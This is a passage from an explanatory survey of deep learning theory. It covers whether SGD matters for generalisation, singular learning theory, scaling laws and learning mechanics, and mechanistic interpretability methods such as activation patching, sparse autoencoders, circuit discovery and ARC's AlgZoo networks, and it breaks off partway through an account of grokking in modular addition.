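Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, argued from such experiments that generalisation does not depend strongly on the optimiser. They used a LeNet with more than 10,000 weights and 2 to 32 training images from two classes of either MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10. They grouped the networks by training loss, after rescaling the weights to make the losses comparable. Within each group, guessed networks and SGD-trained networks had similar test accuracy. In slides about the work, Chiang and colleagues note that SGD does much better without this grouping, because most guessed networks have higher losses.

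Chiang and colleagues also trained networks on up to 1,000 images from ten classes, using methods that improve a network through small random changes instead of gradients. These networks generalised about as well as those trained with SGD, which shows that gradients are not essential. They acknowledge that this does not directly test the volume hypothesis, because a step-by-step search has its own biases.

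*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) found that the original comparison had put SGD at a disadvantage. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each initial weight uniformly from between −1 and 1, which is large for a network of this kind. The network's outputs were so large that the loss and its gradient almost vanished as soon as it classified every image correctly, so training effectively stopped while the decision boundary was still close to the examples.

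Peleg and Hein used each method to produce 2,000 LeNets that correctly classified 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. The networks found by guess and check averaged 82.8% on test images. Those trained with SGD averaged 83.6% from the original starting weights and 96.3% from a standard initialisation, which has smaller weights. Smaller weights did not improve the results of guess and check, because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network does not change which class it predicts. Running SGD from the guessed networks improved test accuracy in almost every case.

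These figures are evidence against the strong claim that SGD contributes almost nothing. But guessed networks scored about 33 points above chance, compared with 46 for properly initialised SGD. In this small task, the architecture and the requirement to fit 16 images were enough to produce most of the advantage over chance.

The contribution of SGD also depended on the network's shape. Increasing width improved test accuracy with SGD but left it about the same with guess and check. Increasing depth reduced test accuracy with guess and check, and either reduced it or left it level with SGD. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, though they do not claim that depth is harmful with more data.

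In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler problem where they could prove how width and depth matter. The task is to reconstruct a large table of numbers from a limited number of weighted sums of its entries. This is possible only because the table has low rank, meaning that it combines a few simple row and column patterns. The learner represents the table as a product of weight matrices. With linear and some nonlinear activations, they proved that guess and check gets worse as the matrices get wider, until it does no better than drawing weights without looking at the data. With linear activations and suitably normalised weights, they proved that guess and check improves with depth until it is perfect. In their experiments, gradient descent generalised well throughout.

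The contrast between width and depth makes sense in the linear case. Multiplying two very wide random matrices gives a table whose entries look almost independent, so the measured sums provide little information about the rest of the table. A product of many random matrices tends towards rank one, so deep random networks tend to produce simple tables even before training. The result shows that gradient descent is necessary for generalisation in some cases and unnecessary in others, but it does not establish which case an image classifier resembles.

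With more training data, generalisation may depend more on the architecture and less on SGD. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) compared SGD with random sampling on three architectures and two datasets, and found that SGD's advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. If this holds more widely, the experiments with 16 images overstate how much SGD matters in ordinary training.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a guarantee for a learner that picks uniformly among all weights, up to some maximum size, that fit the data. Suppose that a small network of width $w$ and depth $d$ computes the right answers to within a small tolerance, and that the learner uses a larger ReLU network of width $W$ and depth $D$. The proportion of new inputs on which the learner's answer is wrong by more than the tolerance is then at most about

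$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}$$

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The proof compares the volume of good solutions with the volume of bad solutions that fit the training data. The large network can contain the small one if the weights leading into $w$ neurons in each layer stay close to particular values, which restricts about $wWD$ of its roughly $W^2D$ weights. The others can take any value, so the volume of good solutions is at least about $q^{-wWD}$, where $q$ depends on how precisely the restricted weights must be set. A network that is wrong on a fraction $t$ of inputs fits $n$ random examples with probability at most $e^{-tn}$. Once $tn$ is well above $wWD\ln q$, the bad solutions that fit have much less volume than the good ones. The extra factor of $d$ in the bound appears because small errors in the weights can grow from layer to layer.

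In a network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons and an explanation ten neurons wide, about 100,000 of the 10 million weights are restricted. The guarantee is useful when the data have a small explanation. If the labels are random, no small network computes them, so the bound is not useful. Madhow and Wang also cover the intermediate case in which an adversary has corrupted $m$ of the labels. The bound then contains $wD + m$ instead of $wD$.

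The theorem shows that fitting the data can lead to generalisation without a clever optimiser. It is less informative about networks used in practice, because in this case its guarantee applies only with far more than 100,000 examples. The bound also gets worse as the network widens, while Peleg and Hein's SGD networks improved with width.

### The trade-off in singular learning theory

The volume hypothesis is related to an older idea, that flat minima of the loss generalise well. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains that the two are connected because a flat minimum takes up more of the space of weights. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, makes the connection to volume more precise by measuring how quickly the volume shrinks as the permitted loss approaches the minimum.

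If a network has two weights, $p$ and $q$, and its loss is $p^2 + q^2$, the weights with a loss below $\varepsilon$ form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$. If the loss is instead $p^2$, and $q$ can be anything between −1 and 1, they form a strip of area $4\sqrt\varepsilon$. Lowering $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes the disc 100 times smaller but the strip only 10 times smaller. In general, the volume is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^k$, where $k$ is the learning coefficient. It is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip.

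At an ordinary minimum, $k$ is half the number of weights. In neural networks, $k$ can be much smaller because many changes to the weights do not affect the output. For instance, if a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction to the theory, uses this to argue that networks with more weights than examples are not really overparameterised, and that broad basins do not fully explain generalisation.

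A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every setting of the weights and updates it on the data. After $n$ examples, each setting's probability has been multiplied by a factor proportional to $e^{-nL}$, where $L$ is its average loss. Around a given solution, only weights whose loss is within about $1/n$ of the minimum still count, and their volume is roughly $n^{-k}$. The total probability of the region is therefore proportional to $e^{-nL}n^{-k}$. Taking the negative logarithm gives its free energy:

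$$F \approx nL + k\log n$$

The learner favours the region with the lowest free energy. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.010 and a learning coefficient of 50, and a second has a loss of 0.012 and a coefficient of 10.

| Examples $n$ | Free energy, $L = 0.010$, $k = 50$ | Free energy, $L = 0.012$, $k = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 561 | 212 |
| 250,000 | 3,121 | 3,124 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,691 | 12,138 |

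The second solution is more probable until $n$ reaches about 250,000, although it fits the data less well. The odds reverse abruptly, from more than five million to one in its favour at 240,000 examples to more than a billion to one against it at 260,000. The formula leaves out smaller terms, so the crossing point is approximate.

The free energy also predicts how well a solution generalises, because its increase with each additional example is the expected loss on that example, approximately $L + k/n$. With 10,000 examples, this loss is 0.015 for the first solution and 0.013 for the second, so the second generalises better despite fitting the data worse. The losses are equal at 20,000 examples. Between 20,000 and 250,000 examples, the Bayesian learner still favours the second solution because it predicted earlier examples better when they were new, even though the first would now predict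 new examples better.

Gradient descent does not sample weights in this way. It follows the local slope from one starting point and can stop at a solution whose region has little volume. In the earlier example with two inputs, the ReLU network stayed at the worse solution because its other neurons received no gradient. Large learning rates also push the weights away from regions of high curvature, an effect of the update rule that the free energy does not include. The $n$ in the formula counts examples, not training steps, so a switch between solutions as $n$ grows need not correspond to a switch during a training run.

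SGD and random sampling might still agree approximately. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) cites evidence that SGD behaves like an approximate Bayesian sampler whose prior is the distribution of randomly initialised networks. Peleg and Hein object that the approximation behind this evidence requires infinite width. Their small networks reached different test accuracies depending on whether SGD or random sampling found them, so the agreement cannot be exact in general. The free energy is a plausible guide to which solutions are easy to find, but using it to predict the result of SGD requires separate evidence that it applies.

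### Scaling laws

The test loss of large networks follows a simpler pattern than any of these theories would suggest. Within a family of architectures, it falls as a power of the amount of data, the number of weights or the amount of computation, as long as the other two do not hold it back. For data, the relation has the form

$$L(n) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{n_0}{n}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of data would remove. The exponent $\alpha$ has large practical consequences. Halving the removable part of the loss takes four times as much data if $\alpha$ is 0.5, and 1,024 times as much if it is 0.1.

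Engineers estimate the exponents by training small models. Predicting them from the recipe is much harder, but kernel theory shows where they might come from. Suppose the patterns are numbered from strongest to weakest, and the squared coefficients of the target, $v_i^2$, fall in proportion to $i^{-b}$. If the eigenvalues also follow a power law that falls fast enough, $n$ examples are enough to learn roughly the first $n$ patterns. The remaining patterns add up to an error proportional to $n^{-(b-1)}$, so $\alpha$ is $b - 1$. A small exponent would then mean that much of the task consists of a long tail of weak patterns.

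Other proposed explanations rely on the number of dimensions along which the data vary, or on how networks pack many features into a limited number of neurons. The architecture and the optimiser may also matter. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues wrote that no framework could robustly predict the exponents in advance across realistic settings, although they cited recent work that had begun to make progress. The kernel explanation is hard to apply because the relevant patterns in an ordinary network change as it learns features, and nobody has a list of them for written language.

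### Learning mechanics and its critics

Simon and colleagues argue that a general theory, learning mechanics, is emerging. As evidence, they cite scaling laws, exactly solvable networks, limits such as infinite width, theories that explain hyperparameters, and behaviour that recurs across very different systems.

Work on hyperparameters has produced rules that engineers can apply. For example, if they double the learning rate and the batch size and halve the number of steps, SGD often takes the weights along nearly the same path. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures, also generate almost identical images from the same noise whether they use a transformer or a convolutional architecture. This suggests that some results of training depend on what different training setups have in common, which would make those results easier to explain.

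Much of the programme relies on an assumption that Simon and colleagues call the discretization hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a finite network approximates an infinite one, much as a weather model with a coarse grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Nobody has proved it or even stated it precisely. Simon and colleagues say it would be false if finite size turned out to have a general benefit that could not be obtained any other way.

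The successes so far mostly concern aggregate quantities, such as the average loss or the largest curvature. Averages can hide important differences. For example, the two ResNet-18 runs were equally accurate but disagreed on one in six blended images. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's overall behaviour to psychology. They leave questions of meaning to interpretability and behavioural study because concepts such as "dog" are hard to define mathematically, which is why people train networks to recognise dogs.

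Sceptics point out that researchers have sought a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that modern networks provide many new regularities to explain, that experiments are cheap and fast, and that other sciences also took decades. These are fair reasons for patience, but they would apply equally to a programme that was going to fail. The rules for hyperparameters are better evidence for the programme, because engineers can check them.

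Another objection is that language models are far too complicated for a theory built on small, idealised networks. The reply is that a theory of one component can be useful without a theory of the whole. The transfer of learning rates from small models to large ones supports this, as do NTK-based methods for tracing a model's outputs to its training data. But this reply also narrows the programme's claim considerably, since a collection of such partial theories might never together explain how a language model answers a question. Others object that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues answer that human experts will probably remain involved for some time, and that overseeing AI systems requires a theory that people can follow.

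Some critics argue that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of learning. The no-free-lunch theorem gives their argument a mathematical basis. If inputs can have one of two labels, all the possible ways of labelling them split evenly between the two labels for any input outside the training set. Every learner therefore scores 50% on new inputs when averaged over all possible labellings, so a learner can succeed only because real data have some structure that suits it.

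Simon and colleagues agree that data matter and think both theories are necessary. Zhang and colleagues' table supports this view. Changing only the labels reduced Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to chance, which no theory of the learning process alone could explain. But with the original labels, the fully connected network reached only 52.39%, even though it had more weights than Inception and fitted the training images just as well.

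Theorists know some of the structure that real datasets share. The power spectra of many images and sounds follow a power law, as do word frequencies in text. Simon and colleagues list as an open problem which statistics of a dataset are sufficient to predict what a network will learn from it. For a lazy network, the eigenvalues and coefficients in the kernel formula are sufficient. Theorists have no comparable list for networks that learn features.

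A theory of why trained networks generalise also has to take account of the architecture and the initial weights. In *On the universality of deep learning* (2020), Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved that neural networks trained by SGD can learn, in a reasonable amount of time, anything that any efficient learning algorithm can learn. Their proof uses a network whose connections and initial weights are designed so that the gradient updates carry out the steps of the other algorithm. Nobody trains image classifiers this way, but a claim about everything SGD can produce would have to hold for these networks too, and therefore for practically every efficient learning algorithm. Such a general claim could explain little about image classifiers in particular. To explain more, a theory has to include assumptions about the training setup, such as a standard architecture, random initial weights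 and natural photographs as data.

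## Analysing a finished network from its weights alone

Someone who only wants to know how a particular network computes its output from an input may not need to know how it was trained.

### Why the weights screen off the training history

A trained network's output $f(x;\theta)$ depends only on its input $x$ and its weights $\theta$. Suppose one engineer trains the one-weight network described earlier until its weight is 3, and another engineer types in a 3. Both networks turn an input of 2 into 6, and no test of their outputs could tell them apart. They would also respond identically to further training with the same recipe. In statistical terms, the weights screen off the training history, which means that once you know the weights, knowing how they were produced doesn't help you predict the network's output.

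The strongest argument for studying a trained network separately from its training is that training can affect the network's behaviour only by changing the weights, so the finished network must in principle contain a complete causal explanation of any output. An investigator can also run the network on any input and change any activation, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

The "ur-explanation", the full record of a network's computations, already meets the argument's requirements, so the argument doesn't imply that a shorter explanation exists or that anyone could find one. It also doesn't explain why training produced these weights. The training history may still be useful evidence about which explanation of the weights is correct, even though it affects the output only through the weights.

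*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares mechanistic interpretability to recovering the algorithms of a compiled program. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions and usually discards the programmer's comments and variable names. The machine code still determines everything the program does, and a skilled engineer can often work out how the program works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the same steps for reverse engineering an engine, a piece of software or a neural network: take it apart, propose what each part does, and test the proposals.

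The comparison with a computer program breaks down when we try to divide a network into parts. A programmer divides a program into functions, and a processor's manual gives each instruction one meaning, but a neural network never had source code. Its obvious parts are its neurons, layers and, in a language model, attention heads, which move information between words. Sharkey and colleagues argue that none of these is a natural unit. Many neurons and attention heads are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to extend over several layers.

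Programmers also use concepts that other programmers share, but networks may not. Sharkey and colleagues cite image classifiers that recognise elephants by the texture of their hide, and fish by the fingers of the people holding them. Another of their examples is a small network, similar in design to a language model, that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) by a method based on Fourier transforms.

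### Finding a circuit by changing activations

Most language models are transformers, which consist of attention heads and MLP blocks (small fully connected networks). Each component reads from a running total called the residual stream and adds its own output to it. Researchers draw the model as a graph, with the components as nodes and an edge wherever one component can read another's output. A circuit is a small part of this graph that can carry out some behaviour.

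The search for a circuit starts with a behaviour and a guess about the features it requires. For example, given the sequence A B C D … A B C, a model may predict that D comes next. To do this, it presumably has to represent that C occurred before and that D followed it. The investigator then looks for components that carry this information, often by activation patching.

Activation patching runs the model three times. The clean run uses the original text. The corrupt run uses a version without the relevant information, such as one with a different letter in place of the first D. For the patched run, the investigator repeats one of these runs with one component's activation copied from the other, and lets the rest of the computation proceed normally.

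Suppose the model scores D 4 points higher than the other letter in the clean run and 2 points lower in the corrupt run. If copying one attention head's clean activation into the corrupt run changes the difference from −2 to 2.5, that head has restored 4.5 of the 6 lost points, or 75%. Researchers call this denoising and use it to test whether a component is sufficient for the behaviour. Copying a corrupt activation into the clean run, called noising, tests whether the component is necessary. Some researchers use zeros or averages as the corrupt values instead of activations from another text, and this choice can affect the result.

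Investigators test a whole circuit by corrupting everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour persists. The ACDC algorithm automates the search for circuits by repeatedly removing the edges whose corruption has the least effect.

### Looking for features with sparse autoencoders

Patching a whole component is imprecise if the component carries many features. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but the network must represent three features. It can give each feature its own direction, at 120° to the others: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three. An activation of (−0.5, 0.87) could mean that the second feature is present at strength 1, or that all three are present at strengths 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5. If features are rarely present, the explanation with one feature is much more likely.

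A sparse autoencoder uses this idea to find features without a list of them. It is a second, smaller neural network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $h$ as a combination of a few directions from a large collection:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + c$$

The vector $z$ has many more entries, called latents, than $h$ has neurons. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the two matrices and the constants $b$ and $c$ to make the reconstruction $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a candidate feature. An older design uses ReLU instead of TopK and adds a penalty on the total size of $z$. With either design, the investigator reads the texts that activate a latent most strongly and proposes what it represents. The investigator can then change the latent's value to see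 how the output responds.

Patching and sparse autoencoders both need more than the network's weights. Patching needs example texts, and a sparse autoencoder needs billions of words of text and its own training recipe.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Bayat Makou and colleagues used the copying task to test whether circuits that look different do different things. They sorted the vocabulary of the Pythia language models into four bands by how often each token appears in the models' training data, and built copying problems from each band. For a control set, they drew tokens in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions on five models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights, which produced 75 circuits.

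The circuits for different bands contained different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger, but the models seemed to copy rare and common words by much the same mechanism. Edges specific to one band also helped with the others, and a core of edges found for most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Transferring internal activations between bands did not break the computation. ACDC returned different edges even across repeated runs on the same task within a single band.

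Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch phantom specialization and attribute it to redundancy. If either of two routes through the model is enough, a method that removes edges one at a time has to keep one of them, and a small difference in the data can decide which.

A failure to find specialised mechanisms could mean that the tests are too weak to detect them. The study checked this using small transformers trained on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from memory. Ablation (removing components) confirmed that six of these models used different components for each rule, and the same pipeline detected the difference in all six. On the copying task, the smallest advantage it could reliably detect for a circuit's own band was about 1 to 3 percentage points, depending on the model, so smaller specialisations remain possible. The study did not look at individual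 features inside a component.

The result depended on how strictly the circuits were tested. When testing a circuit, many researchers keep all the outgoing edges of its components, including edges the search had rejected. This made the circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate than they were with only their selected edges.

Different circuits sometimes do indicate different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on variants of one task can overlap little and work poorly on each other's examples. Testing each circuit on the other's inputs distinguishes this case from the copying task, whereas comparing lists of edges would not.

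### Four assumptions behind the search

Simon and colleagues list four assumptions that guide much of mechanistic interpretability. Linear representation means features correspond to directions in the space of activations. Locality means a feature or circuit occupies a particular subset of the model's components. Sparsity means each feature or circuit matters for only a small fraction of inputs. Compositionality means complicated computations are built from simpler, modular ones.

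Sparse autoencoders provide some evidence for linear representation, because many of the directions they find have recognisable meanings. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) generated a short explanation of each latent and tested whether it predicted which texts would activate it. With 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts per latent, the average score was 0.72 out of 1. This shows that the directions often correspond to something describable, but not that the model uses them. Some features may also be irreducibly nonlinear, for example if a model arranged the days of the week in a circle. A sparse autoencoder would have to approximate the circle with several separate directions, which could be chosen in more than one way.

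The evidence that behaviours are localised in a network depends on the size of the parts examined. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits across tasks in Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models. When the parts were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, different examples of a task used largely the same circuit, and removing it reduced accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size. But unrelated tasks also used largely the same MLP blocks. When the parts were single neurons, the circuits were specific to a task but varied from one example to the next. The behaviour therefore depends on particular parts of the model, but neither analysis found a mechanism that was both specific to a task and common to its examples.

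A sparse autoencoder returns sparse latents whether or not the model's own features are sparse, so its results are weak evidence that they are. The results are also weak evidence about compositionality, because the method returns a flat list of features with no indication of how they combine. Paulo and Belrose cite work showing that a second autoencoder can break latents down into more specific ones. They also describe a latent for words starting with L that can fail to activate on "lion" because a more specific latent activates instead. This suggests that features have parts, but that a method that treats them as separate items may divide them in the wrong places.

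### Several explanations of one network

A network with four hidden neurons is enough to show why an explanation may not be unique. It computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. The neurons and the output are

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$$

$$\text{output} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(h_1 - 2h_2 + h_3 + h_4)$$

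where $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, and the answer is "true" if the output exceeds 0.25.

The network gives the right answer for every input with only $h_1$ and $h_2$ active, or with only $h_3$ and $h_4$ active. Six of the 16 subsets of neurons achieve this, but these two pairs are the only ones with no superfluous neurons. Removing $h_2$ from the full network makes it wrongly answer "true" when both inputs are on, so an ablation test would mark $h_2$ as necessary, even though the circuit of $h_3$ and $h_4$ works without it.

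Someone who settles on $h_1$ and $h_2$ can still interpret them in two ways. In terms of logic, $h_1$ is active if either input is on and $h_2$ is active if both are, so the pair computes "either but not both". In terms of arithmetic, $h_1$ counts the inputs that are on and $h_2$ is the carry digit when they are added in binary, so the pair computes the last digit of the sum. Transferring activations of $h_1$ or $h_2$ between runs does not distinguish these interpretations, because both predict the same true-or-false answer after every transfer.

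Méloux and colleagues tested for this problem in 2025 by enumerating every candidate explanation of small networks trained on toy tasks. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), they found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Bayat Makou and colleagues add that an algorithm's variables could also be matched to the network's activations in several ways, and that all of these could satisfy the field's current criteria at once.

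These were toy networks, but *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* extends the test to pre-trained language models from three families. For each question, it tests every subset of the neurons that a typical analysis would report. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect alternative circuits. Each edge contributes something to the final output, and even 40 edges have about a trillion possible subsets. If the right answer scores well above the others, a circuit only needs to approximate the total, and with so many subsets, some that barely overlap will have nearly the same total. The theorem proves that such circuits exist, but not that a search would usually find them.

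Paulo and Belrose tested whether sparse autoencoders find a unique set of features. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the seed for their initial weights differed. Because latents have no fixed order, Paulo and Belrose used a standard algorithm to pair the latents of the two autoencoders in the way that maximised average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the encoder weights and the decoder weights gave the same match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

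Two autoencoders trained from different random seeds shared only 42% of their latents. With seven more seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents still appeared in none of the other eight. On Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, two autoencoders with 131,000 latents each shared 30%.

Some of the unshared latents had clear meanings, though on average they were harder to explain than the shared ones. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its closest match in the other autoencoder had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words. A single autoencoder therefore misses some interpretable features.

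The amount of disagreement depends on the autoencoder's design and training. More latents, or more active latents per input, reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Autoencoders with ReLU and a sparsity penalty shared more latents than those with TopK, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 had found over 90% of latents shared. The language model's weights were the same throughout, so the 42% figure is not a property of the model.

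One reply is that explanations can be useful without being unique. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an autoencoder's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. An engineer might describe the exclusive-or circuit as an adder when connecting it to other arithmetic, and a logician might describe it as a combination of "or" and "and". Both descriptions correctly predict how the circuit behaves. The circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found may be similarly harmless alternatives, since they worked on each other's inputs. Keeping the edges that most searches find also gives a stable core.

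This reply works for many purposes, such as predicting a circuit's answers or correcting a known fault. It doesn't work for verifying that a model will never lie by listing all its features, a hope that Paulo and Belrose also describe. That would require a complete list, and each new seed adds features missing from the earlier lists.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Nobody can try every subset of neurons in a large network, because the number of subsets grows from 16 for four neurons to about $10^{30}$ for 100. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether an algorithm could avoid this search in fully connected networks.

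One problem in analysing a trained network is to find a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that, in isolation, gives the same output as the full network for one particular input. This problem is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it, but no known algorithm finds one efficiently in every case, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. Finding a circuit that works for all possible inputs is even harder, since just checking a proposed circuit may require trying an enormous number of inputs. Similar results hold for finding a small set of neurons to ablate or patch. The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be approximately the smallest.

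An investigator can feasibly check a circuit on a limited set of examples, but not on every possible input. This helps explain why a circuit can look faithful on a test set and fail elsewhere.

Adolfi and colleagues also found that it is easier to search for a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one known breaking point (a neuron whose removal changes the output). To find such a circuit for a single input, an algorithm can start with the whole network and remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The last neuron removed is a breaking point, and the circuit just before its removal is quasi-minimal, though it may still contain unnecessary neurons.

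For example, suppose a search of the exclusive-or network considers $h_2$, $h_1$, $h_3$ and $h_4$ in that order and deletes any neuron the remaining network doesn't need. It keeps $h_2$, deletes $h_1$, and keeps $h_3$ and $h_4$. The resulting network gives the right answers, but $h_2$ became unnecessary once $h_1$ was deleted. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why it often produces useful results that are neither minimal nor reliable on all inputs.

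These are worst-case results. A problem is NP-hard if some instances encode other hard problems, and the proofs construct networks that do so. Training on photographs or text might never produce such networks. Satisfiability problems, a kind of logic puzzle, are also NP-complete, yet software solves many practical instances well. Adolfi and colleagues suggest borrowing the software's methods to find single-input circuits.

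They concede that trained networks might have an internal structure that makes the search easier, but say that the evidence so far is against it. Part of that evidence is that different search methods return different circuits, but they would also do so if a network contained many valid circuits and finding one was easy. Circuits that fail to reproduce the model's behaviour are better evidence that the search is hard, although they may only reflect the limits of current methods.

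### Tiny networks that remain unexplained

If size were the main obstacle, very small networks should be easy to explain. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, released a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights to test this. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes work on networks that read a sequence of random numbers, one at a time, and report the position of the second largest. Their hidden activations follow the rule

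$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{hh}\,h_t + W_{hi}\,x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the next number, and a final matrix turns the last activations into a score for each position.

ARC requires an explanation of a network to yield an estimate of the network's accuracy, deduced from its structure instead of from a sample of test inputs. For practical purposes, the estimate should be at least as accurate as one obtained by sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC's standard for full understanding is stricter and is measured in bits of surprise. The surprise of the coincidences that the explanation has to point out, plus any surprise that remains about the accuracy afterwards, should total no more than the number of bits that training used to select the network.

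The smallest network ARC discusses has two hidden neurons and 10 weights, and it compares two numbers. In a version built by hand, the neurons hold $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)$ after processing both numbers, so which neuron is active depends on which number is larger. The trained network does nearly the same, but its decision boundary is slightly tilted. From the size of the tilt, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate as precisely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of inputs. The explanation involved about 40 bits of surprise, 22 of them for two pairs of coefficients that agreed to within 1 part in 2,048. ARC considers this network fully understood.

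For the network with four hidden neurons, three numbers and 32 weights, checking every case separately no longer gave an adequate explanation. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. It believes it "more-or-less" understands this network, which is right 98.5% of the time.

ARC has not fully explained the network with 16 hidden neurons and 432 weights, which takes sequences of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, or zero if none was positive, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. After the sequence 3, 1, 5, they hold 3 and 2. Three other neurons use these values to work out what the maximum would be with one number left out. This helps because leaving out the largest number makes the second largest the maximum. ARC used this principle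 to build a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons, which reached 99% accuracy.

But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in the handmade one. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, with larger errors for the more complicated neurons. ARC therefore has no estimate of the accuracy that competes with sampling, and says that producing one would be a major breakthrough. Sampling is hard to match because 10,000 random sequences are enough to estimate an accuracy of 95.3% to within about 0.2 percentage points.

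Readers of ARC's post made some progress. The comment *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)* gives a formula for four neurons, based on the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. The formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation in their activations, but the commenter had not examined ten of the other neurons. Another reader found that almost every ablation sharply reduced accuracy, and that the network encodes its answer differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second largest. Someone replied asking for an accuracy estimate that derives the correlations from the weights, since the reader had partly observed them in experiments.

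In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk on August 31, Hilton (2026) still described the collection as uninterpreted and proposed matching the accuracy of sampling as an intermediate target.

ARC regards fully understanding such networks as practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, which can easily perform the same tasks. That seems right by ARC's own standard, but larger networks may not always be harder to understand. The 432-weight network has to fit its computation into 16 neurons, while the handmade version used 22 and was easy to explain. A larger network might have room to keep its features more separate.

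## Modular addition, a task explained from both the weights and the training

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$, which is 12 on a clock face. Small neural networks can learn this task, and researchers have worked out how some of the trained networks perform it. They have also derived much of what they found from the training procedure.

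### A late jump in test accuracy

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on the task with $p = 113$. The network reads three tokens, the two numbers and an equals sign, and gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers. It has four attention heads, an MLP block of 512 ReLU neurons, and about 227,000 weights in total. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. They used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and set the learning rate to 0.001 and the weight decay to 1. Each run lasted 40,000 steps, and every step used all the training pairs.

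With each of five seeds, the network soon answered every training pair correctly while its test accuracy stayed low. After about 10,000 steps, test accuracy rose quickly to nearly 100%. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) had reported this pattern the year before and named it grokking.

Grokking depends on the amount of training data. Nanda and colleagues saw it when they trained on 30% to 50% of the pairs. With 60% or more, the network generalised immediately, and with 10% or 20% it had not generalised by the end of the run. Their transformer also did not grok without regularisation, but it did with either weight decay or dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

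### Adding numbers as angles

The trained network places each number on a circle. For a whole number $k$, called a frequency, it represents $a$ by the cosine and sine of the angle $A = 2\pi ka/p$, and $b$ by those of $B = 2\pi kb/p$. Adding the numbers then means adding the angles, and a sum and its remainder after division by $p$ fall on the same point because their angles differ by whole turns.

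The network has only the cosines and sines, so it combines their products:

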